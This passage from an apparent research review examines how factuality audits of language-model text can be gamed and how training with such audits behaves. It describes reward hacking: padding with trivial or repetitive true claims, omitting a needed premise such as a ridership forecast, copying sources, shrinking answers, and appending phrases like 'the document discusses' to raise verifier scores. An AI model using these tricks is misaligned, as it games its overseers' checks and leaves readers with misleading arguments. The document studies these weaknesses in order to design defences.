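Ordinary detail can hide an error in the same way. Wanner and colleagues falsified the key fact in answers to questions with a single right answer. The average FActScore was around 60% near the start of the answers, where the false fact tended to be, but 76.6% over the whole text, only six points below the undamaged answers. The answers went on to say other things that were true, which raised the score without anyone adding filler.

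### How the CORE filter works

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, CORE, is a filter between the splitter and the verifier that selects which extracted claims should count.

A small language model first compares every pair of claims, and if one implies the other, at most one of them can stay. The same model also checks whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, because the tools that split sentences into claims sometimes add information. A set share of the selected claims has to pass this check.

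Each claim then gets its surprise weight $w_i$, which for biographies is measured against nine statements that are true of almost anyone. A claim that follows from one of them gets a slightly negative weight. Finally, a solver sets $x_i$ to 1 for the claims it keeps and 0 for the rest, so as to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ implies claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

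Claims with negative weight drop out because including them would lower the total. Only the selected claims go to the verifier, and each counts equally in the score.

For example, a sentence might say that the astronaut Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969. A splitter may extract that whole statement along with three vaguer versions, the vaguest being that he was a pilot. The filter keeps only the most specific version, because it is the most surprising and implies the others, so one true fact doesn't count four times.

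The filter also prevents a model from getting half marks by listing every possibility. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, a splitter may extract "heads", "tails" and "heads and tails". Checking only the first two would give a score of 50%. But the combined claim is so improbable that it outweighs the other two together, so the solver keeps only that claim and the score is 0%.

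The table shows scores before and after filtering, in percent.

| Topic and audit | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 35.4 |
| with CORE | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 70.3 | 36.0 |
| with CORE | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
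| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 75.8 | 80.7 |
| with CORE | 78.3 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| with CORE | 71.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With the filter, the ordinary text scores highest again in every row. The filter also worked in the experiment with falsified biographies, where the corrupted versions never scored higher than the clean ones, however much filler the researchers added.

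Repetitive biographies probably fell to 21.9% partly because paraphrasing introduces errors. Removing duplicates can't explain the whole drop, since one surviving copy of a true fact would still pass. One of the hand-written examples restates in twenty ways that the actress Kalki Koechlin is Indian, and the eighth calls her "an Indian guy". The filter favours the most surprising version, which will often be a wrong one.

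Honest text loses points for the same reason, since specific claims are easier to get wrong than vague ones. The loss is small for biographies but 12 points for medical answers.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, use a simpler test for triviality that needs neither a list of obvious statements nor a solver. They give the verifier the user's question in place of the evidence. If the verifier still accepts a sentence, that sentence needed no evidence and earns nothing. "Line 7 is a bus line" would fail this test because the city's question already includes that fact.

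### The filter applied to line 7

CORE would do little to help the city. When the bus argument is padded with sixteen fillers, none of its twenty claims has to imply another or be true of every bus line, so the solver keeps them all and the score stays at 95%. The filter removes repeated and obvious claims, but a model can still pad its argument with specific facts from a timetable.

If the arguer leaves P4 out, the filter has no effect, because the solver can only choose among claims the splitter has extracted.

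Preferring specific claims can even hurt a careful arguer. The arguer might write that ridership will not rise, and that in any case it will stay below 109,000 rides a year. The first claim implies the second, so the filter drops the second, even though the argument needs it.

Jiang and colleagues allow for an extra term that multiplies a claim's weight by 1 if the sentence it came from is relevant and by 0 if not. This would probably remove a separate sentence about the colour of the buses. However, the term applies to whole sentences, so an arguer could write that line 7, which stops at the station and uses green buses, cost €1.2 million. That sentence is plainly relevant, so the filler claims in it would keep their weight.

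Relevance is also hard to judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a different filter, in which a language model labels each claim as relevant or not. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they agreed with the model on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so nearly half of those removed claims were relevant. Such mistakes may be tolerable in a biography, but in an argument the filter could remove P4.

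### Phrases with no content

Some verifiers also give high scores to sentences that assert nothing. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six automatic methods for scoring whether a summary agrees with its source document. These methods don't search for evidence, and most audits apply them only at the last stage, if at all. But two of the six, AlignScore and MiniCheck, served as verifiers in Hu and colleagues' splitting experiments.

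Ramprasad and Wallace searched for phrases that might raise scores by looking for word pairs typical of the top-scoring fifth of summaries under each method. The pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tried the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a full sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

On their own, these phrases scored on average more than 0.2 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than the real summaries under SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as having people correct actual errors, and often more than switching to a larger model that summarises better.

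The table gives one example for each of the four methods. Ramprasad and Wallace picked striking examples, so the jumps are much larger than average.

| Method | Subject of the statement | Statement alone | Phrase alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | People in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Benefits of an encoding method | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | Release date of a games console | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
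| MiniCheck | "Structural memory" in water | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

How much this matters depends on how an auditor or developer uses the score. If a claim needs 0.5 to pass, the water claim still fails despite its enormous jump, and an average gain of 0.1 to 0.15 changes the result only for claims that were already close to 0.5. If a developer uses the raw score as a training reward, any gain increases the reward.

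Splitting the text into claims before scoring would separate the phrase from the claim next to it, so the phrase could no longer raise that claim's score. But the phrase might then become a separate claim, and it scores close to 1 by itself. An extractor that keeps only verifiable claims, like VeriScore's, should discard it.

One of the other tests used something closer to ordinary filler. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known errors and had a model add the least relevant sentence it could find in the source document. The errors remained, but the same four methods often raised the score at least as much as they did when someone fixed the errors.

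Adding the phrases barely changed the scores from the sixth method, a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini to rate the summary. A different weakness was that its ratings depended partly on the model's prior knowledge. When the source document contradicted well-known facts, the method rated the true but unsupported summary higher than the supported one in about 3% of cases, up from 0.2% with accurate documents.

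These results are from 2024, and an audit that runs a current large model as its verifier is probably much harder to fool with a stock phrase. But small verifiers are still used, because training needs an enormous number of verdicts and small models take little compute. Pham and colleagues, for example, used a version of MiniCheck to compute their reward in 2026.

### Whether ordinary training would find these tricks

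In all these experiments, researchers chose the trick and then measured how well it scored. The results show that a model can raise its audit score without adding any useful information. They are much weaker evidence that a model trained in the usual way would start doing so, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Some of the judges accepted certain answers that contained no mathematics. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product exposure. Twelve of their 36 main runs ended in exploitation, and in all twelve the model first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure.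 The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

Without fine-tuning on empty answers, the model almost never wrote them. Only 19 of 174,760 responses counted as empty, and three control runs of 300 training steps each showed no exploitation. When the researchers first mixed empty answers into the fine-tuning data, all three matching runs showed exploitation. The experiment used one model with 1.5 billion parameters and problems with whole-number answers, so the results may not carry over to larger models or longer texts.

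Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to produce filler, then measured how easily the filler passed the audit. They did not measure how often an untrained arguer pads or omits, which probably varies a great deal from trick to trick.

Hardly any model would mention in an ordinary biography that a footballer breathes, so such a claim might never come up in training. True but irrelevant detail is much more common. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports it in about two fifths of the biographies from each method that wrote long answers. Sentences that need no evidence are also common. They made up 21.5% of what one of Pham and colleagues' models wrote before training, and 67.4% after training that rewarded supported sentences and penalised copying.

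Leaving out a premise may be the easiest habit for a model to learn in training. People often leave premises out unintentionally, as the engineers' records of their decisions suggest, and an audit of the stated claims never rejects an argument for omitting one.

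## Training runs that used the audit as a reward

Several groups have used audit scores as a reward to train models to answer factual questions, but none has trained a model this way to argue for a conclusion. The developers report that their models made fewer unsupported claims after training. When the reward measured only precision, however, judges usually preferred the untrained model's answers, and developers have tried adding other terms to the reward to prevent this.

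### Meta's reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives the fullest account of such training. Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to reason before answering questions that call for several paragraphs of facts. They expected precision alone to be a poor reward, because a model gets a perfect score whether it states one correct fact or fifty, and stating one is much easier. Rewarding detail as well would not be enough, since a model could recite the same Wikipedia article for every question.

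Something similar happened in an early experiment. When the researchers asked who Leon Wildes is, the model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered to discuss immigration law instead and gave many correct facts about it. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost nothing about Leon Wildes. An arguer could do the same by following a thin case for scrapping line 7 with a long, accurate account of how cities run buses.

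The reward they settled on has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

$F$ is the number of claims that VeriScore marks as supported, and $T$ is the number it extracts. $J$ is 1 if the original model, acting as a judge, rates the new answer higher than one it writes itself, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much detail counts, and $\mu$ controls how much the judge's rating counts. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

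Adding one to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers, even when $\lambda$ is zero. An answer with one true claim and no others gets 1/2 from the first term, while an answer with nine true claims gets 9/10.

VeriScore took about two minutes to score each answer, which was too slow for a training run that needed scores for roughly 16,000 answers. The researchers cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running the searches and checks in parallel.

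### What each term changed

The researchers trained the model with different combinations of the three terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
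| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the model made 12 fewer unsupported claims per answer and 6.5 more supported ones. The drop in unsupported claims can explain nearly all of the gain in precision, since 23.5 supported claims and 10.1 unsupported ones would give a precision of 70%. So the model seems to have learned mainly to leave claims out, which is usually good in a biography. But VeriScore also marks a claim as unsupported when the search is inconclusive, so we can't tell from the counts how many of the missing claims were false. A model trained this way to argue about line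 7 would probably drop its forecast of ridership (P4).

Rewarding precision alone had already made the facts less relevant. Adding the detail term reduced the win rate further, to 36.9%, although precision and detail both improved. The researchers found that the model had inflated both scores with general statements that were true but less relevant.

The detail term is surprisingly small for such an effect. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward. The same claims add about 0.04 through the precision term, because the remaining errors become a smaller share of all claims. So most of the incentive to pad already existed when precision was the only reward, as the calculation for the plain average predicts. Chance may also have contributed to the difference between the two runs, since the paper gives one result per setting and no estimate of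 how much repeated runs would vary.

Replacing the detail term with the judge raised the win rate to 54.4%, but precision was 1.6 points lower than in the run that rewarded precision alone. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims barely differ between those two runs, so the judge seems to have affected which facts the model chose more than how many it stated. The researchers used the version trained with the judge as their main model. Its win rate ranged from 65.2% on LongFact, which asks about specific objects and concepts, to 47.1% on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult prompts.

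They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance. They chose pairs whose answers differed greatly in precision but by no more than 10% in length, so that the model would not simply learn to write less. Matching the lengths kept the answers long, and precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as in the main model, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

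The researchers did not check the answers by hand, citing the cost. They used different models for training and for the final evaluation, both to verify claims and to judge answers, so the gains are less likely to depend on the quirks of one model. But both verifiers followed the VeriScore procedure, so a weakness in that procedure would affect both.

### How much filler the judge can offset

The judge's preference is worth 0.1, and an answer that loses it can make up the difference with filler. At the main model's average counts, adding 22 true but irrelevant claims would raise the first term by 0.1. That is a lot for an answer with 40 claims, and the model evidently didn't add that many. But the judge gives only a yes or no, so once an answer has lost the comparison, adding more irrelevant facts raises precision with no further penalty from the judge.

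*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found this weakness in a reward of the same general form, which it calls FactGRPO. The average reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, because the factuality term dominated the relevance term. Two other rewards in the comparison had different flaws. One rewarded brevity, and the other looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which does not work for ordinary questions because they have no title.

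*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, anticipates the same problem. It warns that a penalty based on the share of false statements encourages a model to lower its measured error rate by adding correct statements of little value instead of correcting the core errors. Its reward penalises errors in core diagnostic statements much more heavily than errors in marginal ones, and adjusts the factuality penalty according to how well the answer does on the medical task. This should work well against padding in a diagnosis, where the core statements are fairly easy to identify, but such weights apply only to statements the model has made.

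Models can also raise their scores by copying. In tests on models that answer from retrieved documents, *Copying Is Not Grounding* found that rewarding agreement with those documents led the models to copy sentences from them. Common defences shifted the problem without solving it. In an argument, copied sentences would be well-supported premises, but they might not support the conclusion. For example, sentences copied from a timetable would give no reason to close a bus line.

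### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen and colleagues instead used an all-or-nothing check for contradictions, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. Padding an answer with true statements doesn't raise its reward, whether or not the answer contains an error.

They collected the evidence before training. Their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, they searched Google using the recorded answer, saved up to ten pages, and discarded the prompt if they found fewer than three. During training, the verifier read the eight saved passages most relevant to the new answer. Using saved pages made the reward two to four times faster to compute than VeriScore, but the evidence covers mostly what the recorded answer discussed. If that answer said nothing about ridership, a false claim about ridership would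 probably pass.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence does not support, so lower is better. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge general answer quality, and higher scores are better.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Biography | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
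| Hallucination rate, WildHallucination | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Average of the two | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% comes from the biographies alone, though the paper's introduction presents it as the result for long answers in general. On WildHallucination, the two rewards did about equally well. The big difference was on AlpacaEval, where the model trained with VeriScore lost 12.5 points and the one trained with Binary RAR lost less than one.

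This comparison probably doesn't show that Binary RAR beats Meta's final reward. Chen and colleagues don't mention a relevance judge when describing their VeriScore reward, and Meta's model also lost quality when precision was its only reward. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the AlpacaEval result depends partly on how they chose the stopping point.

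Binary RAR cut the number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. After training, the model also declined to answer 55% of the short factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%.

Chen and colleagues then tested variants of the reward. A pass/fail reward with a VeriScore threshold of 50% still damaged general quality. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led the model to produce true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Binary scoring, testing for contradictions and judging the whole answer each failed without the other two, so the combination seems to matter.

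The combination has its own loophole, because a very short answer contains little to contradict. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. Nothing in the reward favors informative answers, so the model stays informative only by staying close to how it wrote before training. An arguer trained this way would probably also keep its old habits in stating assumptions. If it rarely mentioned ridership before training, neither the reward nor the penalty would encourage it to start.

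*Only Say What You Know* trained five models with its own versions of the Meta reward and Binary RAR, to compare them with a new method, and had much less success with both. Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6% after training with Binary RAR, whereas the figures from Chen and colleagues imply a rise from about 24% to 54%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta reward left average precision at about 63% but raised the model's score for providing enough supported claims from 67.7 to 80.6. Researchers often tune a rival method less carefully than their own, and the scoring differed too. Still, the size of the gap suggests that these gains depend a good deal on the details of training.

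### Rewards for coverage

Binary RAR relies on the original model's habits to keep answers informative. A reward can instead ask for particular content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method developed at Baidu that gives the model a checklist for each question. They sample eight answers from the original model, split them into claims, and check the claims against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims, then remove duplicates and items of low importance. During training, another model compares each new answer with the list, and the coverage reward is

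$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}} + N_{\text{missing}}}$$

Adding an irrelevant true fact doesn't raise this score, and omitting a listed item lowers it. A separate reward measures accuracy on the listed items that the answer addresses. A small model, trained on claims that Li and colleagues had already verified, scores the truthfulness of claims that aren't on the list, so training requires no searches.

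They varied the weights on these rewards when training Qwen2.5-14B. In the table, recall is the number of supported facts divided by a target of 32, capped at 1.

| Coverage | Accuracy on list | Truthfulness | FActScore | Recall (LongWiki) | Win rate (LongFact) | Win rate (Factory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 46.8% | 0.66 | – | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 48.8% | 0.68 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
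| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.68 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.43 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 69.6% | 0.37 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

When the reward put no weight on coverage, the model got its best FActScores but its worst win rates, and recall fell by more than a third. With the mixed reward in the third row, FActScore was about eight points lower than with truthfulness alone, but the judge preferred the model's answers far more often.

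These win rates aren't comparable with Meta's. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank answers for factuality and comprehensiveness, and a judge using those criteria may rank answers higher for including extra facts. When they trained a different starting model on FActScore alone, its win rate on LongFact was 29.6%, and adding a reward for the number of claims raised it to 70.3%. In Meta's runs, the extra reward for detail lowered the win rate. The training setups differed in other ways too, but whether a judge marks down padding probably depends a lot on the criteria developers give it.

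A checklist is the most direct defence against omission in these training runs, because it lowers the score when an answer leaves something out. The current checklist would not stop an arguer from leaving out P4, though. It contains only claims that the original model made in one of its eight samples and that Wikipedia supports, and no encyclopedia supports a forecast of next year's ridership. If someone asked for the case against line 7, the checklist might include the cost of the line and the price of a taxi, and an arguer could cover every item without mentioning the assumption that connects them.

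A checklist for arguments would need to contain questions as well as facts. An item such as "how will cheap taxis affect the number of rides?" requires only that the arguer address it, not that the answer be verified. The list also shouldn't come only from the arguer. If the arguer never thinks of ridership in eight attempts, a list drawn from those attempts won't include it.

### Training a model to label what it knows

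*Only Say What You Know* uses the audit to produce training examples instead of a reward. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning. Steps with enough supported claims are labelled "reliable", steps with nothing to check are labelled "nonverifiable", and the rest are labelled "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only facts from reliable steps. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer together.

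For Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% but lowered the score for providing enough supported claims from 79.4 to 73.1. Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the model's answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. VeriScore both supplied the labels and measured the results, so some of the gain may reflect a better match to VeriScore's scoring criteria.

Separating the reasoning from the answer is a problem for arguments, because a model might reason that ridership will stay flat, label that step unreliable, and then leave it out of the case for taxis. The instructions to GPT-5 allow it to "downweight, soften, or omit" such information. Softening would be fine, because the reader would still learn that the saving depends on ridership staying roughly where it is. Omitting it would leave the reader with the same incomplete argument as before, even though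 the model had identified the weak point. A version for arguments could require the answer to include any unreliable step that the conclusion depends on, and its label.

### Testing whether evidence affects the answer

An arguer can cite a document without having used it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, found this in research agents, models that search for information over several steps. They replaced two agents' search results with the single word "content". The agent trained with ordinary rewards for format and correct answers wrote that it had found the information and carried on. The agent trained with their method noted that nothing relevant had come back and decided to try another tool.

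Their method requires the agent to state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite them by number. The training program then tampers with the evidence at one step. Suppose the agent said yes, and the probability it gave to "yes" was $q$. The program replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic, measures the new probability $q'$, and gives a reward of

$$q - q'$$

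The reward is high if the agent loses confidence when the evidence disappears. If the agent had said no, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards an increase in confidence instead. An outside judge also scores whether the cited evidence supports the final answer. As the agent improves, the reward depends less on the judge's score and more on whether the answer is correct.

A language model judged 78.0% of the agent's answers correct on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, compared with 67.4% for a rival agent that the researchers trained with the same tools. Tampering with two steps instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result. When the researchers removed the score for agreement between answer and evidence, training often collapsed in its later stages.

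The tampering test measures the agent's opinion of the evidence, not its conclusion. An agent could learn to notice that a passage is off topic and still write what it had planned. For an argument, changing a fact and checking whether the conclusion changes would be more informative. If the documents give the price of a taxi ride as €35 instead of €11, replacing the bus would cost about €1.4 million, and the arguer should stop recommending the replacement. If the documents say that line 7 no longer stops at the station, the conclusion should stay the same.

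This could even expose P4. The auditor could insert a report saying that rides tripled in a similar town. The same increase here would bring the cost to €1.35 million. If the arguer still promises a saving and doesn't discuss the report, it is treating ridership as fixed without saying so. But the auditor can only insert such a report if someone has already thought of ridership.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents on artificial questions built from a series of connected facts, and directly rewards the links between those facts. A fact earns credit only if the agent identifies the people or things involved, cites a web page that supports it, and connects it to the final answer through other supported facts. The station stop would earn nothing, even though it is true and about the right bus. The method works because its designers built the questions, so they know which facts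 belong in the chain. Nobody has such a chain for line 7. If an auditor reconstructed one from the arguer's own text, the passenger count, the taxi price and the cost of the bus would connect, and the chain would look complete without P4.

### From relevant answers to supported conclusions

In Meta's runs, a judge of general quality and relevance compensated for much of what the precision score missed. That works for factual questions because a relevant true fact is usually part of a good answer, but in an argument a sentence can be true and relevant without helping the argument. The judge may even score the version without P4 higher, since an argument often reads better when its weakest assumption is unstated.

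Even if the judge always preferred the candid version of the bus argument, the arguer would still score higher under Meta's main reward by leaving P4 out. The candid version has three supported claims out of four, which gives 3/5, and the judge adds 0.1, for a total of 0.70. The version without P4 gets 3/4 and nothing from the judge, for a total of 0.75. In an argument with 39 supported claims and one forecast, dropping the forecast would gain only about 0.02, so the judge's 0.1 would outweigh that gain. A fixed bonus therefore does least to discourage such omissions in short arguments.

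Multiplying the terms would work better than adding them. The judge would decide whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises, and the argument would get no reward if it doesn't. The candid argument would then get 0.60. The version with the omission would get 0.75 if the judge missed the gap and 0 if it noticed, so the candid argument would get a higher reward on average as long as the judge caught more than one omission in five. This assumes that the judge never rejects the candid argument by mistake. If it did so a quarter of the time, it would have to catch more than two omissions in five. *Baichuan-M3* takes a step in this direction by adjusting its factuality penalty according to performance on the medical task.

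Such a reward depends heavily on the judge, because training would push the arguer towards whatever the judge fails to notice. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a checker's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it held up during training. A developer would therefore need to keep testing the judge on arguments from the model in training, including some from which people had removed a premise.

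Replacing the judge with a pure accuracy check would not solve this, and relying on the judge alone would be worse. Qwen3-8B's average hallucination rate rose from 61.9% to 65.4% when Chen and colleagues trained it only on a language model's rating of overall quality. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

The reward should also treat an uncertain forecast differently from a false statement, as Binary RAR's contradiction test usually does. Using that test with a list of questions the argument must address would give the arguer a reason to discuss ridership, even if only to say that nobody knows how it will change.

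To check whether such a reward is working, developers could take a set of arguments whose necessary assumptions people have already identified, and count how many of those assumptions the model states before and after training. Precision and win rate can't show this, because both can rise while P4 disappears. None of the training runs on factual answers included a similar measurement. They reported counts of supported claims, which would be the same whether the model had dropped a doubtful birth date or the premise its whole case depended on.

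## Tests on misleading texts whose every sentence is true

A text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, and a check that takes claims one at a time can easily miss this. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark of such texts, MontageLie, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They rearranged true events from 1,303 source texts to suggest false causes, at four levels of difficulty.

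Suppose ridership on line 7 fell in January and the city cut the timetable in March to save money. A writer who mentions the cut first and then the fall in ridership states two facts, but many readers will conclude that the cut drove passengers away.

The researchers measured how well automatic checkers told faithful texts from misleading ones. Their measure, AUC, is the probability (in percent) that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, so guessing gives 50. FActScore got 50.45, barely better than guessing, because it averages over a list of facts, and reordering the list doesn't change the average. Language models that judged the whole text did better, but even the best one tested, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 64.23, which means it would rank the misleading text higher in more than a third of pairs.

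Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called DoveScore, which checks both the individual facts and the order of events. It scored 65.25, which is 14.8 points above FActScore but only about one point above GPT-4o-mini, which judged each text without splitting it. Using GPT-4o-mini alone would therefore have provided nearly all of the gain.

Nobody appears to have published MontageLie results for newer judges. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025, and today's best models would probably do much better, since the checker has the source text and can compare the order of events. An auditor of the bus argument has no source text, and checking the order of events wouldn't expose P4 anyway, because P4 is about how many people will take taxis.

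### True facts about different people

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had already found a related failure that models produced without being asked to. They collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, gave models passages retrieved for each name, and asked for a biography. One Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a man from American football. Wikipedia supports both facts, so the biography scored 100% on FActScore.

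Their corrected score first groups the facts that an uninformed reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page. This lowered the score of a biography of "John Hemming" that mixed facts about three men from 100% to 71%. When people annotated the biographies, the corrected scores of two open models were 8% to 16% below their FActScores.

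The bus argument would have the same fault if P1 gave the number of passengers on this city's line 7 and P2 gave the cost of another city's line 7. An auditor could catch that by requiring both figures to come from the same budget report. But this check would miss the gap in the actual argument, because P1 to P3 do belong together.

### What readers add for themselves

Reordering facts can mislead readers because they infer more than a text states. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her. Readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it caused the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them, although both halves are true.

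They mainly target fact-checking systems that translate claims into formal logic and accept whatever follows from verified premises. For example, "tariffs on French goods will rise by 10%" logically implies "tariffs will rise for France or for some other European countries." But people who hear "A or B" usually conclude that B is a real possibility, and the premise gives no reason to think so.

People also tend to hear "if" as "only if". An arguer could write that if the city keeps line 7, it will spend €1.2 million on the line next year. A checker with the city's budget would probably accept this. Many readers will infer that the city will spend less if it scraps the line. The arguer never had to assert that conclusion, which depends on P4.

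Chan and colleagues suggest checking these inferences too. A language model would list what readers are likely to conclude from a claim, a logic program would test each conclusion against the verified premises, and the claim's score would depend on the share that passed. For the bus argument, the list might include "the city will pay €451,000 for taxis next year". That doesn't follow from last year's passenger count, so it would fail and lower the score.

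They haven't tested the proposal, and its score is another plain average, so an arguer could pad it with claims whose implications are obvious.

Chan and colleagues argue that automated systems could learn to write statements that pass a logic filter and still mislead. They are answering the objection that people who want to mislead assert falsehoods rather than carefully wording compound statements. Their answer seems right for a model trained against such a filter. They also doubt that showing users the logical derivation would help much, since many users won't read it or won't notice what it leaves out.

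*RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, supports part of the proposal. Models could often infer the likely interpretation of a message from just the claim and its context. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when that depended on omitted information. So a model might correctly predict that readers will expect a saving, but fail to identify ridership as the missing information.

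Other benchmarks of misleading omission rely on someone already having the missing facts. In *AuditFraudBench* (2026), annotators judged passages from company filings alongside evidence from enforcement cases. They could see, for instance, that a company had attributed growth to customer demand when it came from booking revenue early. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares previews of news stories with the full stories. These are good tests of whether a checker can spot an omission when it has the full record, but an auditor of the bus argument has no record of next year's ridership.

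### Why splitting can lose what a text implies

Kekatos and colleagues treat Chan's argument as a limit on formal fact-checking. Splitting a text into separate claims preserves truth if the claims are all true exactly when the text is. Even a split that does this perfectly can lose what the text implied, because implications often come from the order of the sentences or from the writer putting two of them together. For example, readers who see "Ridership fell" next to "the city cut the timetable" may infer that one caused the other, but that implication is lost when a program lists the sentences as separate claims.

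Existing systems can't guarantee even the weaker property that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no accepted criterion for when it does. They suggest defining one in natural logic, a method of reasoning over a sentence's words without translating them into formulas, and then testing existing splitters against it.

They add that the problem is less serious for arithmetic, and cite VeriFin, a system that uses a logic solver to check financial claims against filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

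The bus argument is mostly arithmetic, so a solver could certify the sums behind the saving. But its guarantee covers only the formula it receives. If the translation uses last year's 41,000 passengers as next year's taxi rides, the solver will certify a saving on the assumption that ridership stays the same, and that assumption won't appear in the proof. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of such a mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate.

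### Having a model supply the missing premise

An auditor can also ask a model to write down the premises the arguer left unstated. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* describes a system that does this and then uses logic to test whether the conclusion follows.

A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, receives a premise and a conclusion and writes one to three short steps that connect them. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and another program turns the graphs into logical formulas. Everyday sentences rarely match word for word, so the system treats two parts of formulas as the same if their wording is similar enough. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, "a tiger is walking" matches "a tiger is moving", because their similarity is 0.85. A second model looks for parts that contradict each other.

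Finally, a solver checks the result. If $P$ is the stated premise, $D$ the added steps and $C$ the conclusion, then $C$ follows exactly when

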